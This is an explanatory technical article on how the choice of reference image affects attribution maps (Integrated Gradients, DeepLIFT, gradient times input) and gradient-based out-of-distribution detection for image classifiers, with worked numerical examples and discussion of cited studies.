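# Choosing the reference image in attribution and out-of-distribution detection for image models

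## Attribution, reference images and out-of-distribution inputs

Attribution methods explain a single decision of an image classifier, such as "this is a killer whale", by giving every pixel a score for its part in that decision. Many of them compare the image with a reference image that represents the absence of content and is traditionally all black. Out-of-distribution detection, a separate line of work, aims to detect when a classifier receives an image unlike its training data. Some detectors, including GAIA, reuse the mathematics of attribution, so the choice of reference image arises for them too.

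### From pixels to an attribution map

A digital image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Let 0 be the darkest value and 1 the brightest. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose constants (the weights) come from training. It turns the list of pixel values into one number per class, called a logit or class score. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. A further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

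probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It therefore matters whether a method explains the logit or the probability, and papers differ on this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for an output between 0 and 1, which fits a probability.

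The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cat photograph in which a minimal change to one pixel lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. If that change made the pixel brighter by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the gradient is roughly −0.001 divided by 1/255, or about −0.26. The minus sign means that brightening the pixel lowers the score. In practice, gradients are computed by backpropagation, which gets all of them from one forward and one backward pass, whereas changing pixels one at a time would take one run of the network for every pixel plus one for the original image. Training also uses backpropagation, but to find how the error responds to the weights, while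 attribution keeps the weights fixed and finds how the score responds to the pixels or the network's internal features.

An attribution map is a heatmap that shows one score for each pixel of an image. The score is positive if the pixel raised the output, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it hardly mattered. The maps printed in papers often leave out some of this information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), for instance, adds up the scores of the three colour channels, drops the sign, and caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the map. Readers can then see which pixels were influential, but not whether they counted for or against the class.

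### Why a contribution needs a comparison

The raw gradient was one of the earliest attribution maps. It measures only how the output would respond to a very slight change in each pixel. Mucsányi and colleagues find it odd to explain a prediction by contrast with an imperceptibly altered copy of the same image. A more practical problem is that the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input x, whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no credit, even though the output is 1 and would have been 0 at x = 0. Real classifiers flatten out in much the same way. Once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "goldfinch", a small change to any one pixel barely changes the score.

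People usually want to know how much a pixel contributed to a classifier's score, which can only be measured relative to a reference. For example, suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in a certain pixel, and the pixel is mid-grey, at 0.5. Compared with a black pixel (0), it adds 1.5 to the score. Compared with a white pixel (1), it subtracts 1.5, and compared with mid-grey it contributes nothing. The classifier, image and gradient are the same in all three cases, so the differences, including the change of sign, come only from the choice of reference.

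Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a reference to the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive attribution method, meaning one that splits a prediction into a sum of contributions, requires a reference point, whether or not its users state one. For example, a common method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Because a pixel's value is also its difference from zero, this method implicitly compares the image with an image of zeros. The plain gradient depends on no reference value, but gradients do not add up to the prediction, so they are not shares of it.

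Measuring a contribution as a difference from absence requires a definition of absence. Cooperative game theory, from which several attribution methods descend, has a clear one. The theory divides a group's winnings among its members by comparing what each coalition would earn with and without a given member, and a member is either in the coalition or out of it. Text comes close to this, since deleting a word still leaves a string of words. But Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that one can't simply remove a pixel from an image. Researchers usually replace it with another value and hope that the network treats the substitute as meaningless.

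A substitute value can't reliably represent a missing pixel because it has to come from the same range as real pixel values. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) relays the objection, from earlier work by Ancona and others, that the network receives the same number whether a pixel is "missing" or actually has that value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example from outside imaging, in which a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, but its users let zero stand for "no information about blood sugar". A real reading of zero would be fatal, but because it equals the reference value, the method attributes none of the model's warning to blood sugar.

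Medical images raise the same difficulty. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, work with pressure recordings of the oesophagus, in which disease can show up as the lack of a normal pressure pattern. Because low values there are a symptom, an all-zero image resembles the illness in the places where the reference ought to lack it. They ask for two properties that are easily confused. The reference should give the classifier no evidence for the class, and it should also be a state that could plausibly occur, in their case a healthy patient's recording. A blank image may give no evidence for the class without being a plausible recording.

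How hard it is to remove part of an image depends partly on the type of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and computes a response at each position, so it needs a complete grid of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Jain and colleagues remove part of an image by dropping its tokens and running the transformer on the rest. This is about as close as image models come to truly removing part of the input, but it only works on whole patches (16 by 16 pixels in their main experiments). A method that scores single pixels, or that fades an image in gradually, still has to replace the missing content with something.

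Most of this literature calls the comparison image a "baseline". Machine-learning papers also use that word for an established method that a new method has to beat, and a paper on detection may well use it in both senses. Below, "reference" means the comparison input, and "baseline" appears only in titles.

### Inputs from outside the training distribution

A classifier has no built-in way to reject an input. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so a network trained on the ten digits will still divide 100% among them when shown a photograph of a shoe, and it may assign nearly all of that to one digit. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, demonstrates this with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Its predictions have very low uncertainty for some of the clothes but are uncertain for some ordinary digits.

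Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and those that do not are out-of-distribution (OOD). The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines OOD inputs as those belonging to none of the classes in the training set. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) also includes corrupted images and images from a different domain. Benchmarks mostly use images from new classes. Under any of these definitions, whether an image is OOD depends on the training set as well as the image.

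Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, light strokes on a black ground, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog".
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs, spread over a hundred other classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that nearly everyone uses, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks typically receive at around 224 by 224 pixels.

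A picture of an otter is in-distribution for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 but out-of-distribution (OOD) for one trained on CIFAR-10. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore uses each CIFAR dataset to test detectors for the other. It classifies these pairs as "near-OOD" because the two datasets look alike and differ only in their classes. MNIST digits are "far-OOD" for a CIFAR classifier, and are easier for most detectors to identify. The distinction between near and far is less clear for ImageNet, because few subjects are clearly remote from all of its thousand varied classes.

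Nearly all detectors compute a single score for each input and compare it with a threshold to accept or reject the input. If a higher score means a more unusual input, raising the threshold rejects fewer familiar images by mistake but accepts more unfamiliar ones. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the ideal score is the probability density of the input among OOD images divided by its density among ID images. No other score makes fewer errors of one kind for a given rate of the other. But nobody knows either density, so working detectors use substitutes. A simple one is the classifier's top probability, with a low value taken as a warning. Others use gradients, and the reference image matters again for these detectors.

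### Measuring a detector

FPR95, one of two figures in almost every results table, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. For example, if a detector accepts 95 of 100 ID images and, at the same threshold, 60 of 200 OOD images, its FPR95 is 60/200, or 30%.

The second, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

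AUROC and FPR95 can disagree badly. Imagine a detector that ranks 94 of 100 ID images below every OOD image and the other six above every OOD image. Its AUROC is 0.94, which looks respectable. But to accept 95 ID images, it must accept at least one of those six, and therefore every OOD image too, so its FPR95 is 100%. Papers also define FPR95 differently. Lu and colleagues treat ID as the "positive" class, as above, whereas Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD as positive and measure the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. For the imaginary detector that share is 6%, so FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

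An attribution method needs a reference image that represents "nothing", but a classifier's training photographs probably include no all-black frames or dogs with a black square in place of the snout. Such images are out-of-distribution (OOD), so the network's output on them is no more trustworthy than its output on any other unfamiliar input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) therefore requires a reference to remove information without producing OOD images. A detector built on attribution gradients involves the same choice of reference, at least in its derivation.

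## How the reference image shapes an attribution map

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, gradually turns the reference image into the image it explains and collects gradients on the way. Write x for the image, r for the reference and F for the output of interest. At a fraction α of the way along, every pixel has covered the same fraction α of the distance from its reference value to its real one. If the reference is black, the images in between are dimmed copies of the photograph. The attribution of pixel i is

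IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient of pixel i along the path. Programs approximate it by taking the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averaging the results:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(r + (k/m)(x − r))/∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring this sum within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

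The reference affects both factors, which Morasso and colleagues call Delta and Cumulated Gradients. Delta is the difference between a pixel and its reference value, so a pixel equal to its reference value gets zero attribution whatever the gradients are. This is why dark objects tend to vanish from maps made with a black reference, as Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues observed in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020). Cumulated Gradients depend on the reference because it determines where the path starts and therefore which in-between images the network receives.

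The sign of an attribution is easy to misread because the attribution is a product. Morasso and colleagues give the example of a model that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients partly by the volume of the hippocampus. A positive attribution towards "healthy" could come from a volume above the reference in a model that favours large volumes, or from a volume below the reference in a model that favours small ones. The researchers therefore recommend reading the two factors separately wherever the direction of an effect matters.

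### Why the attributions add up

IG satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(r), the output at the image minus the output at the reference. In each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times movement. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these changes add up to F(x) − F(r) over the whole path. Adding the same products for pixel i alone gives its attribution, because the pixel moves at a constant speed and covers xᵢ − rᵢ in total. The attributions therefore also sum to F(x) − F(r).

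The single-input network from the previous section shows the calculation at its simplest. Its formula is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in image networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With reference 0 and input 2, the gradient at the input misses the whole rise from 0 to 1. IG instead averages the slope over the path (1 in the first half, 0 in the second), which gives 0.5, and multiplies by the difference of 2, so the attribution is 1. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, give it as 2, but completeness rules that out, since the output rises by only 1.)

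Users can also check the approximation with completeness. If the slope at the kink counts as zero, the sum for this network is 0.8 with ten points and 0.98 with a hundred. The known total is 1, so ten points are too few. But users can't tell from this check whether the reference was a good one. A reference of 1.5, for example, would lie on the flat part of the curve along with the input. IG would then return zero, and completeness would hold perfectly because the output is 1 at both ends.

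Completeness is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify IG:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this in the example above. IG passes, because completeness assigns the whole difference to the one feature that changed.
- A companion axiom, sometimes called Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
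- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

In work on the economics of cost sharing, Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that only path methods always satisfy completeness, Dummy, implementation invariance and linearity together. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the reference image to the input image. Only the straight path also guarantees that two interchangeable input variables with equal values get equal attributions. According to Walker and colleagues, later work restricts the axioms to functions that never decrease. Completeness holds without this restriction, because the derivation above doesn't use it.

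All of these axioms hold for any reference image, whether it is a black frame or an unrelated photograph. They narrow the choice of path from the reference to the input, but the user still has to choose the reference.

The choice of path from the reference to the input is also open to dispute. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG gives the entire output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. They object to Shapley–Shubik mainly because it requires so much computation (an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders) and because it feeds the network mixtures of image and reference that may look like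 nothing in its training data.

### A dark pixel beside a bright one

A two-pixel example shows how much the reference can change an attribution map. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₂(1 − x₁), which is large when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright. The input is (0, 1), where F reaches its maximum of 1. The gradient is −x₂ for the first pixel and 1 − x₁ for the second, so brightening the first pixel lowers the output and brightening the second raises it.

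A black reference starts the path at (0, 0). The first pixel is already black and doesn't change, while the second brightens from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to the first pixel goes from 0 to −1 and averages −0.5, but the pixel's difference from the reference is 0, so its attribution is 0, even though turning it white would bring the output down to 0. The gradient with respect to the second pixel is 1 along the whole path and its difference from the reference is 1, so its attribution is 1.

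A white reference reverses the result. The second pixel now stays put, the first darkens from 1 to 0 with a gradient of −1 throughout, and its attribution is (−1) × (−1) = 1. From mid-grey, both pixels move by half a unit and share the credit equally:

| Reference | F at the reference | Differences | Average gradients | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
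| White (1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.75, 0.75) | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.75 |

The mid-grey attributions sum to 0.75 because F is already 0.25 at the reference, and IG only distributes the change.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the reference scores near zero, so that they can read the attributions as shares of the output itself. Here, black, white and the reversed pair (1, 0) all pass that test, but black and white give opposite maps, and IG gives each pixel 0.5 from the reversed pair. The test is therefore not enough to choose between references. It would also reject mid-grey, the only one of the three uniform shades that credits both pixels.

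### Methods with an open or a hidden reference

IG is one of several methods that require the user to supply a reference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced another, DeepLIFT. It runs both the image and the reference through the network and records how strongly every internal unit responds to each. Its basic rule, Rescale, then replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output between reference and image, divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation multiplies slopes.

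In the single-input network, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel. Multiplying the ratio by the input difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This matches IG and takes a single backward pass.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference based on what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used an image of all zeros, the value of the background. For DNA sequences, they used the typical frequency of each letter, or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

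Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT was a good and faster approximation of IG on most of their tasks. It broke down in networks that multiply units together, where it also loses completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, because the chain rule holds for gradients but not for DeepLIFT's ratios over large steps. For min(x₁, x₂), both IG and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues, who proposed Rescale, consider this misleading and offer a second rule, RevealCancel, that splits the credit equally.

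Gradient times input has an implicit zero reference, which is easiest to see in a linear model, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The gradient of input i is wᵢ everywhere, so its average along any path is also wᵢ, and IG gives wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). If every rᵢ is zero, this becomes wᵢxᵢ, which is gradient times input. The attributions then sum to F(x) − b, where b is the output for an input of zeros. For nonlinear functions, the two methods can give different results. In the single-input network, gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0, while IG gives 1. In the two-pixel example, gradient times input gives (0, 1), the same map as IG with a black reference, and the user cannot choose a white reference instead.

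Ancona and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reference with a linear forecast of capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The gradient is higher for the second investment, since each dollar in it returns ten. Gradient times input is higher for the first, at $105,000 against $10,000. They call the gradient a local attribution, suited to deciding what to change, and the product a global one, suited to explaining the total. A different reference can reverse the order again. With a reference of $99,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the contributions are $1,050 and $10,000.

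Other methods also have an implicit zero reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs. Occlusion replaces one pixel at a time and records how the output changes, so its reference is the replacement value. Ancona and colleagues also proved that all the methods they compared give the same result for a linear model when the reference is zero.

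### Gradients from the flat part of the path

The reference also affects the attribution map through the length of the path. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), by the researchers who later published IG, reports how an Inception network's top probability changed as thirty random ImageNet photographs were brightened from black. The probability levelled off for every image, and for most it did so by about α = 0.2, or a fifth of full brightness. A photograph that dim apparently holds nearly all the evidence the network needs. This flattening, called saturation, also occurred in the network's internal layers, so the squashing effect of softmax was not the whole cause.

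IG was designed to handle saturation by including gradients from the part of the path where the output still changes. But it also includes gradients from the part where the output is flat, and these can be large, because a flat output only requires the pixels' effects to cancel out. If one pixel raises the score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the output doesn't change, but both pixels accumulate large attributions.

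In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much saturation affects integrated gradients (IG). They split the integral at the first point on the path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise, calling the part before it LeftIG and the part after it RightIG. The two add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the attributions in RightIG sum to only 10% of the rise. The study used 2,500 ImageNet validation images and three older networks, with 200 steps and a zero reference, which the paper's illustration shows as a grey image. The table gives average size, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares), and average similarity, measured by the cosine, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale.

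| Network | α at 90% of the rise | Size of RightIG relative to LeftIG | Similarity of full IG to LeftIG | Similarity of full IG to RightIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, then, the part of the path that produced a tenth of the rise influenced the map more than the rest. With the split at 99% of the rise, RightIG was still larger for Inception-v3 and, narrowly, for ResNet-50. These measurements suggest that the gradients in the flat region are individually smaller than those in the steep part but well above zero, and that there are many more of them. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's description of saturation, in which gradients near zero wash out important features.

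Miglani and colleagues then tested whether LeftIG alone, a variant they call Split IG, makes a better map. They deleted the top-ranked pixels in one run and the bottom-ranked pixels in another, and measured the area between the two output curves. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for LeftIG, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for RightIG, and the order was the same for the other networks. LeftIG also changed least when they added slight noise to the image. They deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the same value as the reference. This is fair to both LeftIG and full IG, but it doesn't show whether another reference would saturate less, a question they raise for further work.

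It also matters whether the attribution explains the logit or the probability. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the class logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Explaining the probability therefore reduces the flat region's contribution when the network is nearly certain, but does little when the output levels off at a lower probability. Saturation also appears to depend on the task. On MNIST digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that IG performed about as well as gradient times input, and inferred that saturation is uncommon there.

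Integrated Decision Gradients, a later method by Walker and colleagues, weights the path more finely. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so parts of the path where the output is flat contribute nothing. They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images with a black reference. On ResNet-101, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.108, compared with 0.148 for LeftIG and 0.181 for IG, and it also scored best in the other eleven comparisons. They say the method preserves completeness, but the single-input network is a counterexample. Its output changes at rate 2 over the first half of the path, so the weighting doubles the attribution from 1 to 2. Tests that use only the ranking of pixels cannot detect this error.

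Averaging over several references can worsen the attribution if the references lie on the path itself. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that this averaging is the same as keeping the original reference and giving each gradient a weight that grows from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. If the output rises early and then flattens, this weighting gives the flat part more influence. In the single-input network, references spread evenly along the path would reduce the attribution from 1 to 0.25.

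Other researchers change the route from the reference to the image. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the least important pixels first, which keeps completeness but, as Sarpong and Commey point out, no longer treats interchangeable inputs equally. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, break the difference between reference and image into components and add the largest first, so that broad structure appears before detail. In their method, the reference determines the shape of the route as well as its start.

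A third group of methods drops the factor xᵢ − rᵢ. At each step, they divide the change in the output among the pixels according to their squared gradients. With plain squared-gradient weights, as in an earlier method called IDGI, the two-pixel example with a black reference gives about (0.21, 0.79) instead of (0, 1), so the dark pixel gets some credit. A white reference gives about (0.79, 0.21). The choice of reference matters less than before, but it still determines which pixel gets more credit.

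Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, soften these weights with a temperature setting that keeps them close to equal unless some gradients stand out. On ImageNet, their maps were about 55 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, and matched object outlines about 28% better. On tests of whether the top-ranked pixels drive the prediction, they led by an average of 0.44%. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a map that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable, and Myana and colleagues warn against relying on it. They also replaced their black reference with twelve alternatives on two networks. Other constant colours gave results close to the original, while the other kinds of reference changed the results more.

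## Why black is the usual reference and what it hides

The standard argument for a black reference comes from the paper that introduced IG. Sundararajan and colleagues used black for both of their image networks, an ImageNet classifier and a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and gave four reasons for the choice.

One reason black is the usual reference is that a black image passes Sundararajan and colleagues' test of a near-zero class score. But a low score isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, then use it as the reference for a photograph of an elephant. Traces of the microscope could then appear in the attribution map. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the reference to contain no signal, and people intuitively see black as the absence of signal.

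A black image is a valid input to an image model, since a camera with its lens cap on produces one. For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a vector of zeros in place of each word, which corresponds to no real text. The paper justifies this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros is the limit of unimportance. This reasoning doesn't apply to pixels, because training doesn't change their values, and an unimportant patch of sky stays as bright as it was.

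The last reason is visual. An image of random noise contains no objects either, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

Two of these reasons, the empty look and the clean edges, concern the people who read the map rather than the network. A black image is also a valid input, but Goh and colleagues point out that it is a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks, so it can be unlike anything in the training data.

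Ancona and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for using zeros as the reference. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear step. If every bias is zero and the nonlinear step turns zero into zero, as ReLU does, an input of zeros produces zeros in every layer, including the logits, so softmax gives every class the same probability. Real networks have biases, but they report that the output for an input of zeros is often still near zero. They call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

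Zero also has a clear meaning in the economics of cost sharing, from which IG takes much of its theory. In that setting, a participant with zero demand wants nothing from the project, whereas a pixel value of zero means only that the pixel is dark.

### Zero as the software default

Zero is also convenient because some libraries use it by default. In Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, the reference is an optional argument of the IG function. If the user leaves it out, the code uses zero for every input value. The Xplique library also defaults to 0.0, according to its documentation page, DEEL-AI's *integrated gradients*.

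The written advice is more cautious than the code. *Captum: A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* says users need to choose the reference carefully, and lists black, white and the average of the two as common choices for images. Captum's introductory page recommends zeros for "many tasks". A user who reads neither still gets a map, without being prompted to consider what the image is being compared with.

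A more elaborate alternative to a fixed reference is to average over plausible contents for a missing patch, inferred from its surroundings. Ancona and colleagues describe this method as extremely slow and only marginally better.

### Three different zeros

A default of zero is not necessarily a default of black. Most ImageNet networks expect normalised inputs, which a program computes for each colour channel before the image enters the network:

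normalised value = (pixel value − channel mean) / channel standard deviation

PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), an official tutorial, uses the standard ImageNet figures. The means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A black pixel therefore becomes

- red: (0 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −2.12
- green: (0 − 0.456) / 0.224 = −2.04
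- blue: (0 − 0.406) / 0.225 = −1.80

A normalised value of zero, however, means the pixel equals the channel mean. A tensor of zeros is therefore a slightly warm mid-grey, (124, 116, 104) on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The tutorial normalises a photograph of a cat and passes it to Captum's IG function without naming a reference, so the path starts from this grey. TensorFlow's official IG tutorial also uses zeros, but its network takes pixel values between 0 and 1, so the reference is black. That tutorial displays it as a black square and suggests white or random images as alternatives. Readers who followed both tutorials could easily think they had used the same reference.

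Rescaling alone does not change the attributions. Dividing the red values by 0.229 makes each difference from the reference about 4.4 times larger and each gradient 4.4 times smaller, so their product stays the same. A user who wants a black reference for a normalised network can supply the three negative numbers above and get the same map as with ordinary pixel values. With gradient times input, the user cannot choose the implicit reference, which is always the average grey on normalised inputs.

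Papers can be unclear about whether a zero reference is zero before or after normalisation. Goh and colleagues describe their zero reference as a black image but also mention normalised inputs. Both descriptions are correct only if the pixels were set to zero before normalising.

Some methods measure contributions from the features of a hidden layer instead of from pixels, and they use a third kind of zero, a layer in which every unit outputs zero. A black image does not generally produce this state, because its normalised values are strongly negative and a filter with negative weights turns them into a positive response. The average grey comes closer because it leaves only the biases to activate the first layer, but it sets the whole network to zero only in the bias-free case that Ancona and colleagues describe. There may be no image that sets every unit of a given layer to zero.

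| Where the zeros are | Corresponding image | What the network receives | What gets no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | Black | (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80) in every pixel | Black pixels |
| Normalised inputs | Mid-grey, about (124, 116, 104) | (0, 0, 0) in every pixel | Pixels of that grey |
| Features of a hidden layer | Possibly none | Zeros from that layer onwards | Silent units |

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) works with microscope scans of tissue that another network has converted into feature vectors. It rejects an all-zero reference because such a vector may be out-of-distribution and carry an unintended meaning in the feature space. For tumour slides, it takes its reference from tumour-free slides.

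### Dark evidence gets no credit

IG multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference, so a black reference gives black pixels no credit, however the network uses them, as in the two-pixel example. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a black camera whose black pixels can get no credit for the prediction "camera". The software company Seldon's documentation includes the same warning in a worked example, *integrated gradients imagenet*.

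In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) compared IG from a black reference with their own method, Expected Gradients, which draws its references from the dataset. They used ImageNet photographs, a pretrained Inception v4 network and 200 sample points for each method. IG failed to highlight the black pixels. They give pictures but no measurements. The formula guarantees this result for pixels that are exactly black, and the pictures show that the failure is visible in ordinary photographs. As they point out, IG with any constant reference has the same problem with pixels of the reference's colour.

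Nearly black pixels can get some attribution, but a pixel with brightness 0.05 needs an average gradient 18 times as large as that of a pixel with brightness 0.9 to get the same amount. The rule also applies to each colour channel separately. With a black reference, the green and blue channels of a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), get zero attribution, even if the network recognises ripe strawberries partly by their lack of green.

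A black reference can also make the sign of an attribution misleading. No pixel is darker than black, so the difference from the reference is never negative, and an attribution can be positive only if brightening the pixel raises the score, on average, along the path. A pixel that supports a class by being dark therefore can't get a positive attribution. If the dark pixel in the two-pixel example has the value 0.1 instead of 0, its attribution is −0.05, although the output is still 0.9 out of a possible 1. This is correct as a comparison with black, since a completely black pixel would have produced a higher output. But a reader who treats the map as showing the evidence for the class will conclude that the pixel counted against it.

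The retinal maps in the 2017 paper may contain an example. Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges, and inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. With a black reference, the negative values mean only that brightening the interior lowered the predicted severity. We would also expect this if the interiors were dark and the network treated that darkness as a sign of disease.

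A completeness check cannot detect this, because the credit that dark pixels miss goes to brighter ones. For a black cat on a pale sofa, the credit may go to the parts of the sofa that border the cat.

The blind spot does the most harm where dark regions are the main evidence, as they are in skin cancer. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions, divided equally among melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. They used random noise as the reference instead of black, because black is strongly associated with melanoma. The lesion's pixels are close to black, so with a black reference IG would give them almost no importance, while the paler skin around the lesion would get larger multipliers. They base this argument on the IG formula and publish no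 maps made with a black reference, so the paper doesn't show how severe the effect is in practice.

A black reference could also fail here if the network associates black with melanoma, because it may then give the reference a high melanoma score. Suppose the black image scores 0.8 and a patient's photograph scores 0.9. The attributions would sum to 0.1 and explain only the rise from 0.8 to 0.9, leaving out most of what a doctor would want to know. A near-zero score isn't a sensible target with three classes either, since a network with no information about which class was right would give each a score of 0.33.

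### Where black still makes sense

Black remains defensible where a dark pixel means that nothing is there. In MNIST, a black pixel means no ink, which suits the all-zero reference that Shrikumar and colleagues used. But a black reference still hides evidence when two digits differ by a missing stroke. The gap at the top of an open 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9, but the pixels in the gap are black, so they get no credit for the prediction "4". Retinal photographs usually show a bright disc in a black frame, so black at least matches the empty part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues, who rejected black for images of skin, note that it is a common choice for diabetic eye disease.

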